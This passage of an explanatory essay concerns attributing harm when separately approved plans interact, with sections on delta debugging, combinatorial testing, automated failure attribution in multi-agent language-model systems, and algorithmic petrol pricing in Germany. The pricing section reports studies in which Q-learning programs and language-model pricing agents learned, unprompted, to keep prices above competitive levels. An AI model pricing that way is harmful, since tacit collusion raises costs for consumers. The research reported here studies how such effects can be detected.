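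The first count of failures in the Django pairs was wrong, and any auditor could make the same mistake. The researchers had run each change alone against only its own tests, but the merged pair against both sets, so a change that broke the other's tests by itself looked like an interaction. Once they ran the same tests every time, nearly all the apparent interactions disappeared. Before blaming a combination of plans, an auditor has to check each plan alone for the same harm that appeared when both were in force.

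*CodeCRDT* (2025) provides a rougher measurement. It describes a system in which agents edit shared code that merges automatically, so textual conflicts cannot stop the work. A manual check of 60 of its 600 runs put semantic conflicts at about 5–10%. The same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, and it is unclear how those figures fit with the 5–10% average.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add features that overlapped in the same code and let them message each other. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. The researchers chose the overlap deliberately, and the failures they counted include textual conflicts. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents' changes merge cleanly and then fail before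 anyone reviews them. Xia and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Searching the changes by halves

When a failure gets through, an engineer has a version that worked, a version that doesn't, and a list of the changes between them. Testing every combination of changes is impractical unless the list is very short. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced a faster search called *delta debugging*.

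The search splits the list in half and tests each half separately. If one half fails, the search drops the other and splits the failing half again. It finds a single faulty change among eight in at most six tests, and doubling the list adds at most two more.

If the program doesn't fail with either half of the changes alone, the failure must need something from both halves. For example, the program might fail only when changes 3 and 6 are both present. The search then looks through each half in turn while keeping all of the other half in place.

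| Test | Changes included | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | pass | the failure needs something from each half |
| 3 | 1, 2 with 5, 6, 7, 8 | pass | |
| 4 | 3, 4 with 5, 6, 7, 8 | fail | look at 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 3 with 5, 6, 7, 8 | fail | 3 is a culprit |
| 6 | 5, 6 with 1, 2, 3, 4 | fail | look at 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 5 with 1, 2, 3, 4 | pass | 6 is needed |
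| 8 | 6 with 1, 2, 3, 4 | fail | 5 is not needed |

Zeller works through the same case and stops after the seventh test. Strictly, the eighth is necessary, because the first seven don't rule out that the failure needs change 5 as well as change 6. Even if all eight changes were needed, the search would take only 14 tests. It identifies a set of changes but doesn't show how much of the failure is due to each, so changes 3 and 6 are in the same position as plans A and B at the hospital.

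Zeller tried the method on a real failure. A new release of GDB, a program for finding faults in other programs, no longer worked with DDD, a graphical front end Zeller had written. The new release differed from the old one in 178,000 lines, which Zeller's software grouped into 8,721 separate changes. Each rebuild took about six minutes, so testing the changes one by one would have taken 37 days.

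The search needed 470 tests and 48 hours. Most of those tests gave no result, because an arbitrary mixture of changes often does not produce a working program. When Zeller grouped related changes by directory, file and shared names, the search took 289 tests and 20 hours. For another fault, in DDD itself, the search took 31 tests when it ignored the order of the changes and 12 when it used their dates.

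The failure came from a one-line change in GDB. Its programmers had changed "Arguments" to "Argument list" at the start of a message, and DDD, which read that message to learn the program's settings, could not interpret the new wording. The search was right that this change contributed to the failure, since reversing it made the two programs work together again, but that did not show the change was at fault. The new wording was good English, and it was surely unwise to make DDD depend on the exact text of a message. The search could not identify that dependence as a cause because its list contained only changes to GDB. Zeller reversed the line at first and eventually upgraded DDD.

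Delta debugging is guaranteed to find the smallest set of changes that causes a failure only if adding more changes never repairs the failure, no other set of changes could cause it, and every combination clearly passes or fails. The search can often work around unclear results by trying smaller groups of changes, as it did with GDB.

When harm is overdetermined, the assumption that only one set is responsible is false, and the search's result depends on the order of the list. Any two of the three factories could kill the fish. If the search separates A from B and C, it finds that B and C kill the fish and never returns to A. If it puts A and B on the same side, it clears C instead.

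When harm is cumulative, the search can make a worse error and report plans that do no harm together. This is an exception to Zeller's claim that when several sets could be responsible, the search still returns one that causes the failure, though perhaps not the smallest. Suppose any three of four plans are enough to empty a reserve. Plans 1 and 2 pass together, and so do 3 and 4. With 3 and 4 in place, adding plan 1 empties the reserve, so the search keeps 1 and drops 2. With 1 and 2 in place, adding plan 3 empties it, so the search keeps 3 and drops 4. It then reports plans 1 and 3, which don't empty the reserve by themselves. The same steps, applied to the 40 plans that drew on the hospital's fuel, pick out 12 plans that use only 36% of the reserve. An auditor can catch this mistake by running one more replay with only the reported plans.

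### How many changes a failure needs

Delta debugging starts from a known failure. Catching failures beforehand means testing combinations, and the number of tests needed depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions that triggered each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is set to high and the time to 20 minutes, that failure has two conditions.

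No failure studied needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the faults in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex of those faults needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the failures. NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, still treats this pattern as a general rule in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but warns that testing combinations is not guaranteed to find every defect.

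This is only indirectly encouraging for people who review plans, because the conditions are mostly settings and inputs, such as an oven's power, and approved changes may combine differently. The medical figure also covers only the 109 of 342 recalls whose records had enough detail to count the conditions. Engineers find it hard to reproduce a failure that needs a rare coincidence, so such failures may well be more common among the other 233.

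If most failures need only one or two changes, testing takes far fewer runs than the number of pairs suggests, because a single run tests many pairs at once. A *covering array* is a list of runs in which every pair of changes appears in all four combinations: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. Four changes need five runs, one with no changes and four that each leave out a different change.

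Mathematicians worked out the exact minimum number of runs for larger numbers of changes in the 1970s. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* states that *N* runs can cover at most as many changes as there are ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ things from *N* − 1, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Thirteen runs can cover up to 792 changes and 14 can cover up to 1,716, so 1,000 changes need 14 runs.

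Run 1 includes none of the changes. Each change appears in exactly 7 of the other 13 runs, and no two changes have the same set of 7. There are 1,716 such sets, which is more than enough. Any two changes are therefore both absent from run 1. Each also appears in some run without the other, because their sets are different but the same size. They appear together at least once because 7 + 7 is more than 13. With the same method, a million changes would need only 24 runs.

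These few runs can show that a bad pair exists, but they may not identify it. A typical run includes about half of the 1,000 changes, so when it fails, any of more than 100,000 pairs could be the cause, and delta debugging would be needed to narrow them down. Many of the runs might not work at all, because later changes to a program often rely on earlier ones.

Testing pairs can also miss a failure that needs three changes, and covering larger groups takes many more tests. For a device with 20 settings of ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers every pair in 180 tests, but they estimate that covering every group of four could take 20,000.

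### What plans outside software lack

These methods work best when replaying a run takes few resources and gives the same result each time, a test clearly shows whether the failure occurred, and only a few changes are responsible. Plans that people carry out in the world often meet none of these conditions.

Rebuilding GDB took six minutes and hurt nobody, but the hospital cannot repeat the night without plan B. Its auditor can build a simulation, but it will include only the connections someone thought to add, and nobody had thought of the one between the drug stock and the transfers.

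Even in software, results are not always repeatable. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two agents on the same coding task that each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder. Whether one agent spoils the other's work in such a case depends on timing, so a replay might pass by luck and lead the search to drop the changes responsible. A hospital's admissions vary from night to night, so even a perfect simulation would have to run many times, and its result would be a change in the probability of harm. Replays of language-model agents can vary too, because the same model can act differently given the same instructions.

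Failure is usually clear only if people have defined it before the harm occurs. Engineers write most of their tests in advance, so they agree on what counts as failure before anyone looks for a culprit. If the hospital's two plans had delayed treatment by an hour instead of preventing it, the people who approved them might dispute that any harm had occurred.

Testing approvals in small groups misses much cumulative harm. The software studies found no failure that needed more than six conditions, but the fuel reserve ran out only after 34 approvals. Testing those approvals in pairs, or even in groups of six, would have found nothing wrong.

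People also respond when a plan is rejected, whereas the rest of a program stays the same when an engineer removes one change. If the hospital had rejected plan B, its managers would have had to send those patients somewhere else, and an auditor cannot assume that the other site had the drug.

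## Teams of language-model agents: finding the agent and step behind a failure

In a team of AI agents, one language model might plan the work while others search the web, write code or check the result. The log records each message as a step, so when the team fails at a task, an auditor has a complete list of possible causes, as Zeller did with his list of code changes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail silently, without a crash, and that the cause may be an early decision whose effects appear many steps later. *Automated failure attribution* uses software, usually another language model, to read the log of a failed task and identify the agent and step responsible.

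### The first benchmark and the current scores

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the problem and a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains the logs of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed group of specialist agents. Most of the tasks are questions that require several steps of searching and reasoning.

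For Who&When, experts read each log, chose the agent and step they held responsible, and gave a reason. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and settled on final labels over several rounds of discussion. The final labels are therefore careful human opinions, not the results of correcting the step and running the task again.

In the first tests, the best method for finding the agent behind a failure was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at finding the step, and it was right in 14.2%. Agents are easier to identify because a team has only a few of them and each may take many steps. A method can therefore name the right agent but the wrong step.

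Three papers from September and October 2026 report higher scores than these on the same benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, and Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model draw a graph of how the steps depend on each other. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply gave the logs to several recent models and asked which agent and step caused the failure. The short logs in the table come from the automatically assembled teams and average about 9 steps, while the long ones come from Magentic-One and have up to 130.

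| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, as reported by Liao and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Graph method of Wang and colleagues, best model for each column | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| Graph method of Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |

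The rows are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues gave their method the correct answer to each task, but Liao and colleagues did not. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the last two rows differ by a single run on long logs. Still, the best methods now find the step in about half of the short logs and a little over a third of the long ones, so an auditor who acted on the named step would be wrong at least half the time. The best scores for finding the agent are about 67–69% on short logs and 82% on long ones.

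### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang and colleagues look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao and colleagues formulate this as a test of each step: correct the action, let the rest of the run unfold from there, and see whether the task succeeds. This is the but-for test, with the earliest step chosen if several pass.

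*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step differently for TraceElephant, its benchmark of 220 failed runs. It chooses the earliest step at which failure becomes *inevitable*, meaning that every feasible continuation from there ends in failure.

The two definitions can pick out different steps. Suppose a team of agents plans a family's day out. At step 3, the search agent wrongly reports that a museum is open on Mondays. At step 7, a checking agent approves the plan without looking at the museum's own page, and the family finds the doors locked. Correcting step 3 would have saved the trip, so step 3 is the decisive error. But the checker could still have caught the mistake, so failure became inevitable only at step 7.

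Now suppose that at step 3 one agent buys non-refundable museum tickets for the wrong day, and at step 7 another buys non-refundable train tickets to the wrong town. Either mistake ruins the trip, so the failure is overdetermined. Correcting one leaves the other in place, and the first definition finds no decisive error even though two agents plainly blundered. On the second definition, the trip was lost at step 3, and the agent that bought the train tickets escapes notice. (The original wording in Zhang and colleagues can be read as correcting the later actions too, which would make step 3 the culprit here.)

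Wang and colleagues add a rule that when no single correction reverses a failure, the step to choose is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This doesn't settle the case of the two tickets, since neither correction alone helps. But their software scores steps by correcting them cumulatively. A model estimates the final answer with step 1 corrected, then with steps 1 and 2 corrected, and so on. Each step's score is the improvement from adding its correction to the earlier ones. For the two tickets, the improvement comes at step 7.

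| | Decisive error | Inevitability | Cumulative correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure needs both errors | step 3 | step 7 | step 3 |
| Either error is enough | none | step 3 | step 7 |

If steps 3 and 7 were the approvals of the hospital's plans A and B, the decisive error would be the approval of A, while the definition based on inevitability would select the approval of B. Both definitions avoid counting the harm twice by selecting one approval for its place in the sequence, regardless of what either reviewer could have known.

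Inevitability is also hard to judge, because an agent could nearly always notice a mistake and start again. Chen and colleagues deal with this by looking at each agent's assigned job. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is assigned to check facts, they treat the run as recoverable until the checker misses the error, and they hold the checker responsible. That seems a sensible rule for repairing a system, but it brings fault into a finding that was supposed to be about contribution. Two teams could exchange the same messages and get different verdicts because their agents were assigned different jobs.

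People applying this definition agreed fairly well. Chen and colleagues report that, before the three labellers discussed their answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The paper also says that the three divided the runs evenly, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled at that stage.

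### How the methods search a log

The simplest method gives a model the whole log and has it identify the agent and step that caused the failure. A second method shows the model one step at a time and stops when the model identifies a step as the error. A third has the model choose which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

Halving worked well for Zeller because he ran the program to test each half. Here the model only guesses which half contains the faulty step, and a wrong guess rules that step out for good. Finding one step among 30 takes about five correct guesses in a row, so if each guess were right 80% of the time, the search would succeed in only about a third of cases. On TraceElephant, halving found the right step in 12.9% of runs, compared with 28.1% for reading the whole log at once.

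An auditor who can restart the agents could test a suspicion by replaying the task. Chen and colleagues had a model propose up to three suspect steps and describe what each should have produced. They re-ran the task up to the suspect step, changed the agent's instructions to avoid the supposed mistake, and observed the result. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

The gain may be small partly because Chen and colleagues watched only the next three steps. They did not run the tasks to the end because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not have led to success. If so, many of these failures have no decisive error. Chen and colleagues say that their replays check whether the suspect step was a local problem and do not prove that it caused the failure.

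Running to the end would also mean repeating each run many times, because agents' behaviour varies between replays. If the team would have succeeded in four attempts out of ten anyway, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. The FAMAS method replays the failed task repeatedly and compares the runs statistically. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other published methods, none of which had released working code, but could not match the reported scores.

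Liao and colleagues use a model to build a graph linking each step that produces information to the later steps that use it. Starting from the wrong answer, the software follows the links backward and marks where an error entered, where other agents passed it on and where it was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These searches produce up to four suspects, and a model judges which one, if repaired, would have prevented the failure. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on short logs falls from 50.0% to 33.3%.

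In the last stage, which Liao and colleagues call counterfactual verification, a model estimates what would have happened. The cumulative corrections in *DCFA* are also a model's estimates, and neither method runs the task again.

The rule Wang and colleagues use to draw their graph can miss combined harms, which are the cases that matter most here. The software links step *p* to a later step *q* only if *q* would not have happened without *p* and *p* was enough to bring *q* about. Read strictly, this rule produces no link when a result needs two earlier steps, because neither is enough alone. It also produces no link when either step would have been enough, because neither is necessary. The graph would include these links only if the model treated the other step as part of the background.

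One of their examples shows how much judgement the final choice involves. A team had to find the missing character in a short program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, an agent returned an incomplete list of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed the list on unchecked at step 9, and at step 12 a third agent made up a solution from it. The team answered "k", but the correct answer was a backtick.

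Wang and colleagues blame step 12 because they estimate that correcting it would have helped most. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have only partly solved the problem. That is reasonable, but if checking the list was the orchestrator's job, someone following Chen and colleagues might well choose step 9.

**Trained attributors.** Researchers can train a small model on logs where the agent and step at fault are known, instead of asking a general-purpose model. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model with fewer than 10 million parameters on 3,208 labelled runs. On 790 other runs from the same collection, it found the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time, both well above the rates for the large models they tested.

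On Who&When, without further training, the same model found the right step in only 20.1% of runs. Random guessing would score about 14% across the whole benchmark, based on the table above. Auditors face new systems more often than familiar ones, so the 20.1% score is probably the better guide to how the model would perform in an audit. When Jiang and colleagues added the small model's predictions to the prompt for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, the larger model's step accuracy rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

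### What fuller logs add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If an agent gives a wrong date, the log may not show whether it received the wrong date or misread the right one. Chen and colleagues re-examined the 184 runs and estimate that in at least 21% of them, developers cannot reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. This also casts some doubt on the labels for those runs.

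TraceElephant adds each agent's instructions, the messages it could see, and a description of the system. With all of this, a model that could look up individual steps found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the outputs. The 76% improvement in step accuracy that Chen and colleagues report is a relative increase, equal to 13 percentage points.

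Early errors are hard to find even with complete logs. For failures in Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the responsible step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most of that system's failures began early, when the orchestrator was planning and assigning the work.

The summary a reviewer reads before approving a plan is the equivalent of an agent's input. A company that records only who approved which plan, and when, has logged only the outputs. Its auditor could show that a reviewer approved plan B, but not whether the approval was a mistake, because that depends on whether the summary mentioned the cut in stock. Saving the summary at the time takes almost no effort, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterward.

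### What the models encode but do not report

The low scores could mean that language models cannot identify the step that went wrong, or that they identify it internally but still answer incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues tested these explanations on seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each log through a model, recorded the model's internal activations at the end of every step, and trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to pick out the responsible step from those activations.

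In all 14 comparisons (seven models, each with short and long logs), the probe identified the step behind the failure more accurately than the best of three ways of prompting the same model. For the largest model on short logs, the probe found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but don't output it.

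The probe learned from labelled logs in the same benchmark and the prompted model did not, which may explain part of the gap between them. But Zheng and colleagues also found the attention heads (components that determine which parts of the text the model draws on) that focused most often on the responsible step, and used them to push the model's own output toward that step's number. This identified the step more accurately than the best prompt did in all 14 comparisons, though accuracy in identifying the agent sometimes fell. The result supports their explanation for small models. They did not test it on larger ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra does slightly better on short logs than any of the probes.

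A probe would also be awkward to use in an audit because it produces a score for each step but no reasons. The person whose approval was singled out would have no reasoning to dispute.

### Logs with several culprits

Who&When and TraceElephant each give one responsible step per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this is a mistake, because a task can often be done in several ways and people disagree about which strategy was right. It proposes a set of steps instead, each with a reason, and compares the set with expert judgements. This allows two answers to be valid, as in the museum trip, where one expert might blame the bad search and another the missing check.

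Jiang and colleagues also used Aegis-Bench, which allows several faulty agents in one run. It contains more than 9,000 runs from six systems and sorts errors into 14 types. Their model's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 86.5 out of 100 for finding the faulty agents, but 31.8 when it also had to match each agent with its type of error. Wang and colleagues mention another dataset, TRAIL, that catalogues all the errors in a run.

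A list of errors is closer to what an auditor of combined plans needs, but it can show that two agents made mistakes without showing whether the failure required both mistakes or either one alone would have caused it. The auditor has to know this before deciding which approval to withdraw.

### When the plans share no task

Every run in these benchmarks has one goal and one outcome, and most of the benchmarks use definitions that assume one agent acts at a time. Separately approved plans usually lack all three features. At the hospital, plan A cut the night stock and plan B moved the patients, both as intended, so a model that searched either plan's log for the step that went wrong would find nothing. Somebody has to notice the untreated patients first and then work out that these two logs, among perhaps a thousand, are relevant.

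The graph methods would have trouble joining the two logs because they follow information from one agent's message to the next, and the people carrying out plans A and B never exchanged any information. The plans were connected by a drug cupboard they both used, and an auditor could search for plans that involved it only if the logs recorded what each plan used.

The meaning of "correcting" an approval is also unclear. In a team with one task, an action is correct if it helps produce the right answer. For plan A, the auditor must again choose a baseline, such as a rejection or a smaller cut. Which approval is "earliest" is equally uncertain, since the plan proposed first may have been the last to take effect.

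The 40 identical plans that drew on the hospital's fuel reserve show that choosing a single culprit can be arbitrary. Removing any one plan would not have saved the reserve, so there is no decisive error. If approved plans cannot be withdrawn, the reserve's failure became inevitable with the 34th approval. Cumulative correction, which removes plans from the first onward, would instead identify the 7th, because the reserve holds once only 33 remain. All three answers come from the same complete log, and none gives a reason to treat any one plan's reviewer differently from the other 39.

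Wang and colleagues warn against using their method as an automated mechanism for judgement or accountability, and say that it should assist human analysis. The warning matters more for approvals, because an organisation that blames the wrong reviewer may discipline that person and leave the real problem in place, whereas blaming the wrong agent wastes engineers' time.

The rule that Chen and colleagues use for missed checks is the closest to one an organisation could adopt, because it depends on whose job it was to catch the error. But when plans are reviewed one at a time, nobody has the job of comparing them, so the log contains no missed check to which the rule could apply.

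## Pricing algorithms that raise prices only when rivals use them too

The owners of two petrol stations in the same town may each let software set their prices. No log connects the two decisions, and neither owner has to ask what the other is doing. Even so, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) estimated the combined effect of such decisions in Germany. Margins (roughly, the retail price minus tax and the wholesale price) did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software.

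This harm to drivers comes from the interaction between adoptions, so no single adoption would have revealed it. If an owner had tried the software while the rival across the road still set prices by hand, the average margin in that town would have stayed about the same, and a reviewer would have had no reason to object.

### Working out who had adopted

German stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute, so that websites and apps can direct drivers to cheap petrol. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), used reports from 16,027 stations covering January 2016 to December 2018.

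The reports don't show who sets the prices, and petrol companies rarely discuss their software. The economists therefore looked for *structural breaks*, the weeks that best divide a station's record into two pricing patterns. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises the then-forthcoming version of the study, which Clark and Ershov wrote with Assad and Xu. In that version, they looked for breaks in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the clearest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met that condition. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, around when suppliers began to market such software widely in Germany.

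The 2021 working paper used three markers, including the average size of price changes instead of the responses to oil and weather. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine.

Even before adopting, adopters were also in denser areas and faced more competitors than other stations, and their managers may have been better. Any of these differences could affect margins on its own. The economists therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's *other* stations that had adopted. If a brand's headquarters pays for training and equipment, its station in a small town becomes more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to that town. In the working paper, each extra 10 percentage points of adoption elsewhere in the brand raised a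 station's chance of adopting by about 6.5 percentage points.

### Margins with no, one or two adopters

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. The published abstract gives no percentages, and MSI's notice for a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% instead of almost 40%. An early working paper by Assad reported increases of 9% overall and 28% where both of two stations adopted, while the 2021 version reported 9% and 38%. The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern, as none of the working papers found a rise where only one of two stations adopted.

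The 2021 version also gives the result in cents per litre for postcode areas with exactly two stations. The average margin across all stations was 8.3 cents. The table shows the change compared with areas where neither station adopted a pricing algorithm.

| | Station 2 without software | Station 2 with software |
|---|---|---|
| **Station 1 without software** | 0 | no detectable change |
| **Station 1 with software** | no detectable change | +3.2 cents |

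These figures follow the same pattern as the hospital table, with an interaction term of about 3.2 cents, but they are averages for the two stations together. According to the working paper, a lone adopter's margin might rise while its rival's falls, which would leave the average unchanged.

The 38% figure in the bottom right cell also comes from only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station areas. In 69 of them, one station adopted and the other followed later, and in about 30 both adopted in the same month. Of the remaining areas, 780 never had an adopter and 390 had only one.

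### Many small markets instead of a replay

The auditor of the polluted lake could observe only one row of its table. The German petrol data covered about 1,300 areas, with examples of every combination, and some areas moved from one combination to another during the study. The economists could therefore compare each area with its own past and with other areas in the same month, which isn't possible with a single national blackout. Suppose margins rise by 1 cent where neither station adopts an algorithm and by 4.2 cents over the same months where both do. The 1 cent probably reflects something that affected the whole country, which leaves 3.2 cents for the two adoptions.

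This method attributes the average increase to the two stations together. Each station's share still depends on the baseline, as it did for the hospital's two plans, and the statistics give no reason to choose one baseline over another. They also don't show whether margins rose in a particular town, because an average rise of 3.2 cents could come from a rise of 6.4 cents in half of the areas and none in the rest.

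The method also cannot pick out a decision on a particular day. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, so an auditor would have cleared the second station's decision after checking prices in the month that followed it.

The study also cannot measure the effect of conditions that all stations shared. Every station had to publish its prices throughout the period, which let each algorithm track rivals' prices almost perfectly. Shell had also promised in 2015 to match the lowest price nearby for its loyalty-card holders. If the increase needed public prices as well as rival stations' algorithms, that would be a three-way interaction, which the study could not test because no area of Germany lacked public prices. In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that algorithms strengthen competitive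 or anticompetitive tendencies that a market already has, a view that the German results fit but cannot confirm.

### How two algorithms come to charge more

Suppose two stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents a litre, so each makes €1,200. One of them cuts its price by 2 cents and starts taking 4,000 litres a day of sales from the other. If the rival matches the cut the next morning, the first station sells 14,000 litres at a margin of 10 cents and makes €1,400 that day. If the rival matches it within an hour, the first station loses most of those extra sales and makes only about €1,017 that day, less than the €1,200 it would have made without the cut.

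This works only if both stations respond quickly. If only one does, it can discourage its slower rival from cutting prices, but it still gains by cutting its own.

Assad and colleagues found this kind of response in areas where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. A station there became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a rise. Speed is probably not the whole explanation, because stations' average response time fell only modestly after a structural break, from 64 minutes to 54. The year's delay suggests that the algorithms also had to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

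Calvano and colleagues showed in a 2020 simulation that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to cooperate or exchanging messages. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. It mostly charges the price with the best score, sometimes tries another, and updates the scores based on the resulting profit. The programs also learned to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for a while before returning to the high price.

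*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, a replication published in 2026, rewrote the original code in another programming language and confirmed the result, with profit gains of 70–90%. On this scale, 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is what the firms would earn if they acted as a monopoly.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid much of this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Concern about price wars was part of the reason. The August 2026 version also reports that seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially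 changed how high prices went. A manager could therefore read all of an agent's instructions before approving it and see nothing wrong.

### When the effect fails to appear

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes simulations in which several kinds of pricing algorithm played each other for 250,000 rounds. When an algorithm played against itself, prices settled above the competitive level only if it belonged to a family called UCB. This rarely happened when different algorithms were paired. These simulations are true replays, since the researchers could swap one algorithm and run the market again.

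An auditor of the German case would therefore want to know whether neighbouring stations used the same software, but nobody outside the companies knows. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, noted this gap when it rated an early version of the German evidence "weak positive". Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of the software.

Different pricing programs may behave alike if their predictions are similar. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models firms that use predictions about each customer to set that customer's price. Consumers do worse as the firms' predictions become more correlated, even though the firms never communicate. When customers are very sensitive to price, a firm may gain by accepting less accurate predictions that agree more with its rival's.

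People may also decide against the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Prices were higher at first among those who could hand over the decision entirely, but adoption and prices fell as participants gained experience. The paper finds only limited evidence that algorithms encourage collusion when people choose freely, and says this may be a lower bound because firms that expected higher profits would adopt more. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, argues that in real markets lower prices soon give way to higher ones. The year's delay in Germany is closer to that account, although the lab participants had far less time than the petrol stations.

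Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test an algorithm in simulated markets before anyone uses it, and flag it if it punishes price cuts to keep prices high. This is a better test, but it still reviews each plan separately and could miss some harmful pairs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that two sellers can reach nearly monopoly prices with strategies that contain no explicit threat, so a regulator who looked for threats in either strategy would find none.

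### Could the stations have changed for another reason?

The economists never observed a station adopting pricing software. The working paper cites a trade magazine report that software from a2i Systems, a Danish supplier, had been available in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the economists it had never been active there. A critic could reasonably ask whether the breaks reflect something else that happened to stations that year.

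A station that looks like an adopter may only be imitating a rival that adopted the software and began changing prices more often. The economists reply that such imitation would have made lone adopters rare, but they found 390 areas with no more than one adopter. Their results also held when they excluded the roughly 30 areas where both stations seemed to adopt in the same month, which are the most likely cases of imitation.

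They also checked other explanations. The results changed little when they excluded Shell stations and their direct competitors, or when they excluded Aral, a large brand that seemed to adopt early. When they replaced each station's brand with a random one in the instrument, the effect disappeared. Average margins didn't rise significantly at stations without competitors, as they should have if the software had merely tracked costs and demand better. The economists add that adopters they failed to detect would probably make the station-level estimate too small.

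I find these replies fairly convincing about the pattern but less so about its cause. If a headquarters had introduced a new pricing policy in 2017 without any AI, many of its stations would have shown breaks together. The instrument would have counted the policy as AI adoption, and the test with random brands would not have revealed the mistake. The finding that margins rise when both stations change would still hold, but an auditor would have misidentified what the stations' owners had approved.

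### Approving plans in an order that leaves evidence

The study was possible because stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms at different times, which let the economists compare areas with one adopter to areas with two.

An organisation can create this variation deliberately. Suppose a company runs 40 hospitals and is considering plans A and B from the earlier example. It could randomly assign 10 hospitals to neither plan, 10 to A, 10 to B and 10 to both. *Interaction effects* (2022) describes testing one plan at a time as a bet that interactions don't matter, and such tests won't reveal whether they do.

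Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating one plan's average effect. Let σ be the standard deviation between hospitals. The estimate of plan A's average effect compares 20 hospitals with 20 others, so its standard error is √(2σ²/20), or about 0.32σ. The interaction estimate combines four groups of 10, so its standard error is √(4σ²/10), or about 0.63σ. This is twice as large, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many hospitals. The design also puts patients at risk in the 10 hospitals that get both plans, although approving both plans everywhere would expose patients in all 40.

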